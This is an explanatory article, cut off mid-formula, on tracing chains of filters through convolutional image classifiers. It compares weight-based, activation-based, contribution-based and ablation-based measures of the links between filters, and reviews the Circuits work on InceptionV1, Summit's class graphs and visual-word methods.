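# Tracing chains of filters through the layers of an image classifier

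## Filters, links between filters, and chains

An image classifier takes in a picture and scores every category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Its answer is the category with the highest score. From about 2012, the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which compute these scores in a long series of layers. Each layer consists of small pattern detectors called filters. Training produces the filters by adjusting millions of numbers until the scores agree with the labels on example pictures. Because nobody designs the filters, the finished network comes with no explanation of what each one is for.

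Tracing a chain of filters is an attempt to explain one decision, or one kind of decision. A researcher picks out the filters that matter in each layer and links them from the first layer to the last. The result is small enough to draw as a diagram. For example, edge detectors feed a wheel detector, which raises the score for "car". Choosing which filters and connections to include is difficult. A filter usually takes input from every filter in the layer before it, so nearly every pair of filters in neighbouring layers has some connection, and the researcher needs a rule for deciding which connections count.

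### From pixels to a class score

VGG-16 is a good network to learn on because its layout is regular. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) gave it colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a block of 27 weights, a 3 by 3 grid for each colour. To apply it, the network lays the block over a 3 by 3 patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products along with one extra number, the bias. The total is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the block one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until the filter has covered the whole picture.

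The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones as they are: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is a 224 by 224 grid, called the filter's feature map or channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Each number in the grid is an activation, and a filter "fires" wherever its activation is above zero. VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer, so the second layer receives 64 feature maps, and each filter there needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights to cover them all.

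Many papers use "neuron" to mean a filter, which can be confusing. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters but produces about 3.2 million activations per picture, one for each filter at each position. Distill, an online machine learning journal, counted each filter once when it put the size of another network at around 10,000 unique neurons.

Some layers are followed by pooling, which shrinks the maps. VGG-16 uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each 2 by 2 block. Five rounds of pooling shrink the maps from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, while the number of filters per layer grows from 64 to 512. Because of the pooling, a late filter covers a much bigger part of the picture than an early one, even though both are 3 by 3. Stacking layers also increases coverage, since two 3 by 3 layers in a row span 5 by 5 pixels and three span 7 by 7.

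Three fully connected layers follow the thirteenth convolutional layer. Each of their units takes input from every unit in the previous layer, rather than sliding across it as a convolutional filter does. The last layer outputs 1,000 class scores, or logits, which the softmax formula converts into probabilities that add up to one. A chain usually ends at the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "cat" also changes whenever the score for "dog" does.

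The thousand categories come from the 2012 recognition contest of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The contest's version has about 1.3 million pictures for training and 50,000 for validation. Some of the categories are very similar. Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes, for example, and a network that has to tell them apart ends up with many filters for dogs.

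### InceptionV1, VGG-16 and ResNet-50

VGG-16 is a plain stack, so each layer leads directly to only one other, whereas a layer can lead directly to several in the other two networks that researchers most often trace.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. The network is 22 layers deep, and most of those layers sit inside modules that apply filters of different sizes to the same input. The first module has 64 filters of size 1 by 1, 128 of size 3 by 3 and 32 of size 5 by 5, plus a pooling branch that produces 32 more maps. It stacks all 256 maps as input for the next module. Names such as mixed3b and mixed4c, common in the literature on chains, refer to these modules. A 1 by 1 filter has no spatial pattern and only mixes the maps at a single position. To save computation, the network also has small sets of 1 by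 1 filters in front of the larger ones. In the first module, one such set reduces 192 maps to 16 before the 5 by 5 filters. Anyone who traces a chain through InceptionV1 has to decide whether those 16 count as a layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) skipped them by multiplying the two sets of weights together, and acknowledged that this ignores one ReLU.

ResNet-50 adds shortcuts called residual connections, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They had found that adding layers to a plain network could make it worse. A 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one, on the training images as well as on new ones. In a residual network, a block of two or three layers computes a function F of its input x. The network then adds x to the result, giving F(x) + x, and applies a ReLU. With these connections,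 the 34-layer network had a lower error than the 18-layer one.

The shortcut in a residual block adds the block's input to its computed result channel by channel. Output map 7 is input map 7 plus whatever the block computed for that channel. This matters for chains because two filters a whole block apart can have a direct connection that no learned weight describes. Where the number of maps changes, the shortcut has learned weights of its own. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks of three layers each. A signal can go through each block or around it, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible routes, not counting the choice of filters along each one.

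### Paths, chains and circuits

A path consists of exactly one filter from each layer, joined from first to last. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, give the formal version for fully connected networks: a path starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer, and ends at the output. To count paths, multiply the widths of the layers. VGG-16 has two convolutional layers of 64 filters, two of 128, three of 256 and six of 512, which gives

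64² × 128² × 256³ × 512⁶ = 2¹² × 2¹⁴ × 2²⁴ × 2⁵⁴ = 2¹⁰⁴,

or about 2 × 10³¹ paths. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 600 trillion years. And this is the small count, since it treats a filter as one thing wherever in the picture it fires. The network has only 4,224 convolutional filters and about 1.6 million pairs of filters in neighbouring layers, so it is the combining across depth that makes the number explode.

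Lakshminarayanan and Singh treat each ReLU in a network as a gate that is open when its input is positive and shut otherwise. For a given input, a path with every gate open contributes its input value multiplied by all the weights along the path, and a path with any gate shut contributes zero. In a network without biases, these contributions sum exactly to the output. A class score is therefore a sum of positive and negative path contributions, and picking only a few paths leaves out the rest of that sum.

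Experiments can partly show how much that omission matters, and some evidence is encouraging. In *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences*, Keller and Van keirsbilck (2021) drew random paths through the fully connected layers of several trained classifiers, favouring larger weights, and kept only the connections on those paths. Keeping about a tenth of the connections, sometimes less, left test accuracy nearly unchanged. The experiment did not cover the convolutional layers, where the filters are.

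A newer approach searches directly for the strongest paths. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) assign every path a signed contribution, defined so that the contributions sum to the change in the output between a blank baseline and the actual input. Their search builds paths one layer at a time. It computes an upper limit on how strong any completion of each unfinished path could be, and always extends the path with the highest limit. Once a finished path is stronger than every remaining limit, no unexplored path can be stronger. On a laptop, this worked for a fully connected network with about 10²⁸ paths, and in their tests the running time grew in proportion to the number of paths they asked for.

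Their results are also a reason for caution in dropping filters. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues studied a unit in the first hidden layer that was active on pictures of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". That unit has 16,384 paths through the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions along these paths were about as large as in cases where the unit had a strong overall effect, but they cancelled. A method that ranks units by net contribution would have discarded this one.

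Few researchers present single paths, because there are usually too many. Keeping just five filters in each of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers gives 65 filters and 300 links between neighbours, which fit on a page but still contain 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, paths. Researchers therefore usually present a chain, which is a set of filters selected in successive layers together with the links between them. A chain may branch and merge, though papers often call a branching chain a "path" or "pathway".

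Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, use the term "effective path" for a whole set of units and connections, which makes it a chain. Their work shows how an image-level chain differs from a class-level one. For a single picture, they mark each connection as in or out. For a class, they take the union of the chains for every training picture that the network classified correctly, so a connection belongs to the class-level chain if it was in for even one picture. Adding pictures can only enlarge a union, yet the merged chains of all training pictures from all classes covered just 17.2% of the connections in VGG-16 and 22.2% of those in ResNet-50. Those figures depend on a cut-off. At each unit, Qiu and colleagues kept the fewest inputs that could account for half of its value, and requiring a larger share would keep more.

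A class-level chain need not describe any single picture. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored sets of filters, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and that the two sets inhibit each other. A union of the chains from many dog pictures would include both sets. A reader of the diagram might conclude that they work together, even though in a picture of one dog, activity in one set tends to suppress the other. Averaging over pictures, or keeping only links that recur in most of them, gives different chains with different faults. For example, an average can hide a link that is strong in a few pictures and absent from the rest.

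The last term is circuit, which Olah and colleagues use for a subgraph of the network made up of filters, or combinations of filters, and the weights between them. The word has since become common in work on language models, where it usually means a part that one can cut out and run or test by itself. This narrower sense is more useful for classifiers too, because it separates a diagram from a claim about function. A chain shows which filters someone selected and by what rule, and calling it a circuit adds the claim that it holds up when tested by itself.

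Finding a small part of the network that reproduces the original response to a picture does not prove that the network was using that part. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) reports that a search for the smallest such part can select units that are not critical pathways, because they reproduce the response without encoding the input features that matter. It proposes instead choosing units by their contribution to the response, which again raises the question of how to measure a link.

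### Four ways to measure a link

The most direct measure of a link between two filters is the weight. In a convolutional layer, the connection between an earlier filter and a later one is a small grid of weights, nine in VGG-16. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, display these grids as pictures and generally look at the largest weights first. When the earlier filter fires at a given position, it excites the later filter if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. To rank links, a researcher has to reduce each grid to one number, which loses information. In InceptionV1, for example, windows excite a car detector when they are in the upper part of its field and inhibit it when they are in the lower part. If the weights in that grid are summed, the positive and negative values offset each other, so one of the most informative links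 in the network can look weak. Summing absolute values avoids this but discards the signs.

Weights are the same for every picture, which makes them convenient for describing the network in general. They aren't enough to determine what happened with a particular picture, because a filter with a large weight may not have fired.

A second measure ignores the weights and counts how often two filters fire together over many pictures. Correlating their activations is a refinement of the same idea. The idea comes from neuroscience, where a long-standing slogan says that neurons that fire together wire together, and Szegedy and colleagues cited it as one motivation for the design of InceptionV1. But they were deciding how to build a network. In a trained network the connections already exist, and two filters can fire together just because they respond to things that often appear in the same pictures,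 such as wheels and asphalt. If the count is per picture, the filters don't even have to respond to the same part of it. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network in which two units respond to inputs in opposite ways. This pattern suggests that one inhibits the other, but it is impossible to tell from the activations alone whether such a connection exists.

The third measure, contribution, is the weight multiplied by the earlier filter's activation. This product is the amount that the earlier filter added to the later filter's sum for this picture. A similar measure replaces the weight with the gradient, which is the rate at which a later quantity changes when the activation changes a little. Because the gradient works across any number of layers, this version can measure a filter's contribution to the class score directly. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal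 Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, argue that contributions of hidden units reveal causal processes that activations alone do not.

The fourth measure is ablation. The researcher switches off the earlier filter, usually by setting its output to zero, runs the network again, and records how far the later filter's activation drops. Ablation is the closest of the four measures to an ordinary experiment. It is also the slowest, because each filter needs a fresh run, and its results come from an altered network, which may not behave like the original in other respects.

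### One location, four answers

The differences are easiest to see with numbers. Take a filter C in some layer and look at a single place in the picture, so that there are no grids to worry about. Two filters in the layer before, A and B, feed into it:

C = ReLU(2A + B − 3).

At this place A = 1 and B = 4, so C = ReLU(2 + 4 − 3) = 3. A third filter, D, always fires together with B and here has the value 4, but its weight into C is zero.

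Finding which filters fire together takes more than one observation, so this example adds three more places: one where B is 4 and A is silent, one where A is 1 and B is silent, and one where neither fires. C is 1 at the first of these and 0 at the other two. Counting the original place, C fires at two of the four places. B and D also fire at both of those places, but A fires at only one of them.

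| Filter | Weight into C | Activation | Contribution | Drop in C when switched off | Fires when C fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 time in 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 times in 2 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 times in 2 |

A has the largest weight into C, but B contributes twice as much as A. Ablation also ranks B first, though by a smaller margin, because removing B makes the sum 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so C can drop only by the 3 it had. When inputs are ranked by how strongly they fire together with C, D ties with B, even though D has no effect on C. A researcher who kept only the strongest link could therefore draw A to C, B to C or D to C in the same network, depending on the measure.

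The ranking by weight can also change when the network's computation doesn't. Keller and Van keirsbilck point out that in a ReLU network one can multiply a unit's activations by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the result. If A responds four times as strongly and its weight is cut from 2 to 0.5, B now has the larger weight, even though C is still 3, A's contribution is still 2, and ablating A still lowers C by 2.

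Contributions have a different problem, which is that they may not add up to the output. A contributes 2 and B contributes 4, but C is only 3 because the bias, which belongs to neither filter, subtracts 3. Liu and colleagues address this with the averaging in their path contributions. Suppose A and B rise together from zero to their full values. For the first half of the way, the sum is below zero, so C stays at zero and neither filter gets any credit. Over the second half, A rises by 0.5 with weight 2, contributing 1, and B rises by 2 with weight 1, contributing 2. The contributions now add up to 3, and B's is still twice A's.

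Using the gradient instead of the weight can also change the measured contribution. Where A fired alone, weight times activation gives A a contribution of 2, even though C did not fire. The gradient there is zero because a small change in A would not make C fire, so A's contribution measured with the gradient is also zero.

The effect of ablating a filter depends on which other filters are on. Switching A off lowers C by 2 while B is on and by nothing while B is off. Switching B off lowers C by 3 while A is on and by 1 while A is off. The averages are 1 for A and 2 for B, the same as when both filters are turned up gradually. Liu and colleagues found a similar agreement in their own toy network, though it isn't guaranteed in larger ones. With two inputs, each can be tested in only two situations. A filter in the later layers of VGG-16 has 512 inputs, each with 2⁵¹¹ possible situations, so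 ablation studies cover only a few, most often the one where everything else is left on.

These figures for A and B are all correct, but they measure different things: how C is built, how much each filter supplied on this occasion, and what C would lose without it. Saying that A is linked to C, and especially that it is strongly linked, therefore has no definite meaning unless the measure is specified.

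## Chains read directly from the weights

The most detailed chains built from weights come from the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Chris Olah and others, mostly at OpenAI, published in Distill in 2020 and 2021. Nearly all of them concern InceptionV1. A filter computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so someone who knows what each input detects and its weight should be able to work out how the filter works. After trying this, Olah and colleagues were convinced that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", though they had expected to find a mess.

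### Naming a filter and reading its inputs

The first step is to find out what each filter detects, because the weight between two filters can't be interpreted without knowing this. Researchers collect pictures that make a filter fire. They also use feature visualisation, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the filter fires as strongly as possible.

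Photographs and generated pictures complement each other as evidence. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) discusses a filter in the module mixed4b that fires for photographs of dog heads. The photographs alone don't show whether it detects heads, only snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The picture generated for the filter contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which suggests that it detects heads. Generated pictures also serve as labels in the diagrams. A later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), compared them to variable names in a computer program. They hint at what a filter does and are easier to remember than "4c:447", but they don't establish what it does.

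The team gathered much more evidence for a few filters. They drew artificial curves to test the curve detectors, and rotated photographs to check that as one detector stopped firing, the detector for the next orientation started. One member of the team sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly the filter had fired, and his labels matched the activations well.

The second step is to find the filters in the previous layer with the largest weights into the chosen filter and look at each one's grid of weights. Many of these grids are 5 by 5, with 25 numbers each. A large positive number in the top row, for example, means that the earlier filter excites the later one when it fires near the top of the later filter's field of view. To extend the chain, the researcher repeats the procedure for each earlier filter. Olah and colleagues often kept to fewer than a dozen filters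 at a time.

### Curves and circles

The module mixed3b contains a family of ten filters that detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Their main inputs are detectors for lines and simpler curves in the previous module. When an early and a late curve detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid of weights between them form an arc, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. This makes sense because a long curve is made of short ones, and the late filter adds up the evidence for a short curve at each point along the arc. When the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The pattern rotates with the late filter's orientation, so this description applies to all ten filters.

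The negative weights provide another way to test the interpretation. If it is right, a curve facing the wrong way should push the filter's sum well below zero, and lower than an image with no curve would. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the team looked at the sums before the ReLU. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

Some filters depend almost entirely on inhibition. One in mixed3a detects the absence of colour. Nearly all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it fires when they don't. A search for filters that fire together would find none of these inhibitory links.

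Circle detectors show why the position of a weight matters as much as its sign. InceptionV1 has one in mixed3a that gets its input from small curve detectors and a cruder circle detector in the layer before. A simplified version with invented numbers could use four curve detectors, one for each quarter of a circle (top, right, bottom and left). Each has a weight of +1 where its arc belongs and −1 on the opposite side, and the circle detector's bias is −3.

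| Pattern | Arcs where they belong | Arcs on the opposite side | Sum including bias | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle with one quarter missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish scales, with arcs of all kinds everywhere | 4 | 4 | −3 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the fish scales would score as highly as the circle. If the same four detectors had their weights in other positions, the filter would respond to some other shape, such as a wave. A diagram with four arrows from "curve" to "circle" omits the signs and positions of the weights, so the Circuits articles print the grids beside the arrows.

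### Dog heads in two directions

The dog-head chain is longer, at four layers, and includes the mirrored sets of filters for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other at every stage. Within each set, a filter for a head feeds a filter for a head with a neck, and the weights in the grid are positive only on the side of the neck where the head should be.

A later filter takes positive input from both sets and responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". Here too, the grids contain detail that the arrows leave out. The regions of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for the two kinds of head, so the snout ends up in the same place in both cases. A filter that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would have been a much easier way to ignore direction, and Olah and colleagues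 were somewhat surprised that training had produced the more elaborate one.

They add that parts of the head also reach the later head detectors by more direct routes than the mirrored sets. The grids alone don't show how much the network relies on each route. Changing the network is a better test, and Olah reports in his 2020 slides that removing the filter for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result supports the account because the errors depended on the direction the animal was facing. Removing a useful filter could be expected to cause some errors under almost any account of the network. The test covers only one filter, though, so the evidence for the rest of the four-layer chain comes from the weights.

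### Cars, and the dog filters that carry them

The car detector in mixed4c takes its main inputs from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Its weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, while its weights for wheels are positive at the bottom. *Visualizing Weights* also shows this filter as a rough collage, with windows above wheels. For each position in the grid, Voss and colleagues combined all the inputs according to their weights there and generated one picture for the combination. The collage includes every input rather than a chosen few, but it can mislead where one position responds to several quite different things.

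In the next layer, the car filter's output goes to a number of filters that seem to be mainly for detecting dogs, where Olah and colleagues had expected another car detector. They call this superposition, meaning that the network stores a feature across several filters that also detect other things. Such filters, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic.

A later filter can recover information about cars from filters that also respond to dogs. Suppose filter X fires with strength 1 for terriers, filter Y fires with strength 1 for spaniels, and both fire with strength 1 for cars. A later filter that computes ReLU(X + Y − 1) gives 0 for a terrier, 0 for a spaniel and 1 for a car. Its only error is that it also gives 1 when a terrier and a spaniel appear together. As long as such combinations are rare, the network doesn't need a separate car filter in the layer containing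 X and Y, and can use that space for something else.

Olah and colleagues argue from this case that polysemantic filters do not arise only because two features are hard to separate, since the network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier and then mixed them again. Their argument is based on only one example.

The route from wheels to the class score for a car runs through filters labelled "dog". A researcher who drops those filters because they look irrelevant breaks the chain. Keeping them makes the chain hard to interpret, because each weight into or out of them serves several purposes. If two linked filters have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. By 2023 Olah regarded superposition as the central obstacle to this kind of work, because researchers can't really know what the weights are doing without untangling it.

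### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

It is easy to come up with a plausible explanation for a grid of weights after seeing it. A stricter test of the explanation is to write it as a rule, build filters from that rule alone, and check whether they behave like the learned ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for the curve detectors.

The rule applies across five layers. Simple edge detectors combine into detectors for short, rough lines, which combine into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and these combine into the full curve detectors. At each stage the positive weights lie along the shape that the next filter is meant to detect, and each family contains rotated copies of the same filter. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, far too many to set one by one, but a short program can generate them because of the rotated copies. Olah wrote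 such a program in Python, which used the rule to fill in the weights for hundreds of filters without copying the learned values.

The team then showed artificial curves of many radii and orientations to both sets of filters and compared the activations. Cammarata and colleagues found that the handmade detectors "approximate the natural ones" across that range, which is a looser description of the resemblance than a correlation or an error rate would be. The handmade detectors also did not handle changes in colour and texture as well as the learned filters do.

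The rebuild is still the strongest evidence in the Circuits articles that a reading of weights can be right. It shows that the rule is enough to produce roughly the right kind of curve detection. Its weakness with colour and texture suggests that some connections left out of the rule matter on photographs, where curves are rarely clean lines on a plain background. Olah and colleagues had acknowledged that the learned detectors have many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

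### What the weights leave out

The weights are the same for every picture, so they can't show whether the left-facing or the right-facing set made the merged dog-head filter fire for a particular photograph. The Circuits team had to use contributions to explain why a curve detector had fired for a given picture, even though they knew these filters well. Many of the pictures that made one curve detector fire most strongly were of clocks, and the team needed the contributions to confirm that it was responding to the curved rim.

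Effects across several layers are also difficult to read from the weights. The obvious approach is to multiply the weights along each route between two filters and add up the products, ignoring the ReLUs in between. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. They can make a circuit clearer. For example, one filter in mixed3b takes its strongest inputs from five detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and its expanded weights show that together these detectors test for a lack of colour at the centre.

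They can also hide a strong effect completely. InceptionV1 has filters that detect the boundary of an object by a change from fine to coarse texture, in either direction. In simplified form, let *a* be the amount of fine texture on the left and *b* the amount on the right:

P = ReLU(a − b), Q = ReLU(b − a), boundary = P + Q.

The expanded weight from *a* to the boundary filter is zero, the sum of 1 through P and −1 through Q, even though *a* affects the filter's output. When a = 3 and b = 1, the output is 2, and raising *a* to 4 increases the output to 3. When a = 1 and b = 3, the output is also 2, but raising *a* to 2 decreases the output to 1. The weights through P and Q cancel only because the calculation ignores the ReLUs, which let only one path be active at a time. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector.

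Reading a chain from the weights also requires choosing which links to draw. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, question this choice for the car detector. A diagram with only windows, wheels and car bodies leaves out every other connection into the filter, and they ask what justifies this and how well the filter's responses would be preserved without those connections. They also point out that the diagram explains the car detector using filters in the previous layer, such as the wheel detector, which need explaining too.

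To test how best to choose which weight grids to keep, they took 60 filters from each of several trained networks, including a version of Inception. For each filter, they removed most of the weight grids leading to it in all the earlier layers and compared its responses to 2,000 pictures before and after. Keeping the grids with the highest scores on gradient-based measures preserved the responses better than keeping those with the largest weights. One reason is that a grid with large weights may connect to the chosen filter only through a grid with tiny weights in a later layer. This is a fair objection to ranking grids by the size of their weights, but the Circuits team also used their knowledge of what the filters detect, which the experiment doesn't test.

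The same experiments give some evidence that small chains exist. For one filter in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, Hamblin and colleagues cut 12,864 grids down to 13 and still got responses that correlated highly with the originals. Other filters deteriorated quickly as grids were removed, so finding a small diagram that works for one filter doesn't guarantee that one exists for another.

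### Claims, labour and later findings

Olah and colleagues claimed that networks consist of understandable features, that the connections between features are also understandable, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They described their evidence for the third claim as "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but hadn't compared the circuits systematically.

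The work was slow. Olah and colleagues refer to thousands of hours spent studying individual filters, and the curve family, which the team first expected to take a week, took months. By mid-2020, according to Olah, they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 filters quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He also said no one yet understood any non-trivial network as a whole.

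In an online forum discussion of Olah and colleagues, one reader asked what would happen if researchers could explain 95% of the weights but something important lay in the other 5%. Another suggested rebuilding the part that people understand and measuring how much performance the rebuilt network loses. The handmade curve detectors are a small version of that test, covering one family of filters. A third reader thought that the success of very deep residual networks counted against the whole account, because their layers seem to adjust the data gradually rather than assemble it from recognisable parts. Finding curve detectors in a residual network only partly answers this objection, because it shows that the network contains a familiar feature but not how the network builds it.

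Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the curve detectors using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns, each of which may involve many filters. She repeated the test with artificial curves and found patterns that matched the known detectors, along with others for orientations that no single filter covered. A filter that responded to curves in two very different directions split mainly into two separate curve detectors, plus a remnant that still responded to both. Gorton presented these as early examples rather than a systematic survey, but they show that the original chains missed some curve detectors, because the original method could only find those that matched a single filter.

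Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, treat all the curve detectors as measuring one continuous quantity, the curve's orientation. Cammarata, who led the original work on curves, is a co-author. Their method allows a single unit to span several dimensions of a layer's activations, and one such unit responded to curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, most of the variation in that unit comes from three patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn and account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second pattern is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which would explain why some curve filters respond to both.

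On this account, the weight grids that the Circuits team read are real, and they do rotate from one detector to the next. But the ten curve detectors in the diagram are samples from a continuous range, and the gaps between them come from treating each filter as a separate unit.

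## Class-level chains built from which filters fire together

Reading weights is slow, and it doesn't show which filters respond to pictures of a particular class. Several groups have instead run a network on many pictures of one class, recorded the activations, and summarised them as a chain for the whole class. Some also use the weights or experiments on the network to link filters, while others only count which filters tend to fire together.

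### Counting the most active filters

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built class-level chains for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in InceptionV1. Their software, SUMMIT, treats the nine mixed modules as the network's layers and works in three steps.

Summit first finds the most active filters in each picture. It takes each filter's largest activation anywhere in the picture, because an average would dilute a feature that fills only one corner. Within each layer, it records filters from the most active down, as long as their values add up to no more than 3% of the layer's total. Suppose the values in a layer add up to 1,000 and the largest are 14, 9, 6 and 5. The first three add up to 29, and the fourth would take the sum past 30, so Summit records three filters. For each class, it then counts how many pictures each filter was recorded in.

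The second step finds links between filters in successive layers. For each picture and each pair of filters, Summit applies the weights between them to the earlier filter's feature map, which gives the earlier filter's contribution to the later one at every position. The largest contribution is the link's strength in that picture. For each later filter, Summit records the five earlier filters with the strongest links. A count of 400 for a link in a class means that the earlier filter was among the five strongest contributors to the later one in 400 pictures of that class.

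The resulting graph has a few thousand filters and a few hundred thousand links, so the third step cuts it down. Summit scores the filters with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A filter's score depends on how often a random walker would visit it. The walker follows links, favouring those with high counts, and occasionally jumps to a filter chosen according to its activation count. In each layer, Summit keeps the highest-scoring filters until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score. Processing all 1,000 classes took less than a day on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

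The activation counts in the first step are purely statistical. The links use both weights and activations, and PageRank combines the counts with the links. The graph stops at the last module, so the method does not use the weights that turn that module's filters into a class score.

Taking the largest contribution favours excitation, because a filter that only inhibits another has no positive contribution anywhere and will rarely make the top five. The largest contribution may also come from a position where the later filter didn't fire.

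The activation counts have a different weakness, because the rescaling that Keller and Van keirsbilck describe could move a filter into Summit's top 3% without changing what the network computes. *SINF* (2023) avoids this problem by counting a filter as active when its average activation in a picture exceeds 70% of the filter's own range.

Hohman and colleagues also found five filters that were highly active whatever the picture showed, including one that responded to the frame of the image. These filters had appeared as important features in many classes, so the team excluded them and recomputed every graph. This made the graphs easier to read, but the network still has those filters and may use them.

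### Hands holding fish

The best-known result from Summit concerns the tench, a yellow-brown fish that InceptionV1 classifies accurately. Hohman and colleagues found many filters for fingers, hands and people in the early layers of the tench graph, but none for fish or water. The first filters for fish and scales appeared in mixed4d and responded only to the body, with none for a fish's eye, face or fins. The graph also contained a filter for "hands holding fish", with links from filters for "person", "fish" and "scales".

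The team then looked at the training pictures and found that most of them showed a person holding the fish. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which people don't normally hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no filters for people and few for parts of a fish. It showed filters for stripes and quills leading to a late filter for orange fish in water.

Hohman and colleagues concluded that the network represents tench using detectors for people as well as for the fish's body and scales. This is plausible because most training pictures of tench include hands, but filters for hands would fire on those pictures, and so appear in the graph, even if the network ignored people when scoring tench. The links into "hands holding fish" are better evidence because they depend on the network's weights, but they don't show how much that filter adds to the tench score.

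*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) used new pictures from Google Images to test whether a standard ImageNet classifier needs people in the picture to recognise a tench. The network recognised all 40 tench that people were holding, 39 of 40 in nets, and 35 of 40 underwater. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the network can recognise tench without people and is less accurate when the fish is underwater.

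People may still raise the score when they are present. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) altered pictures until a classifier labelled them "tench", and human faces and hands appeared in the results. This comes closer than a count does to showing that the classifier uses people, because the classifier's score guided the changes. But the image generator that keeps the altered pictures realistic may have added some of the hands itself, so the result isn't conclusive. Together, the two experiments suggest that people help the network recognise a tench but aren't necessary.

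Context also affects how well newer models that accept both images and text recognize tench. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five such models with cues that GPT-4 proposed. The cue that made the most difference was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for the other two. These cues changed accuracy by 5.3 to 22 percentage points.

### Clusters of activity and the words they form

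Counting each filter separately loses information about which filters fire together. In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) used these combinations as the nodes of the chain. They treated the activations of all the filters at each position in a layer as one list of numbers, then grouped similar lists from many positions and pictures into clusters called visual words. A visual word might stand for green vegetation even if no single filter responds only to vegetation.

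The clusters come from a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of bell-shaped clouds. The probability of a list of activations x is

p(x) = π₁G₁(x) + π₂G₂(x) + … + π_K G_K(x),

where each G is a cloud with its own centre and spread, and each π is the share of the data that belongs to it. Each position in a new picture gets the word whose cloud most probably produced its activations. For VGG-16, Konforti and colleagues modelled four layers with 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 words, training a separate model for each class they wanted to explain, along with the classes that the network confused with it.

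To link two layers, they counted co-occurrences. Let N(s, t) be the number of times that the lower word t appears in the area feeding a position where the upper word is s. The transition probability is then

P(t | s) = N(s, t) / Σⱼ N(s, j),

where the sum runs over all the lower words. The probability runs from the upper word down to the lower one because the method starts from the network's answer and looks for what lies beneath it.

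The algorithm chooses the lower words that make the upper ones most likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an upper word given the words beneath it depends on how much more often those words appear under it than elsewhere. Konforti and colleagues assumed that the words at different positions are independent, which lets each lower word be scored separately:

score(t) = Σₛ Q(s, t) × log( P(t | s) / P(t) ).

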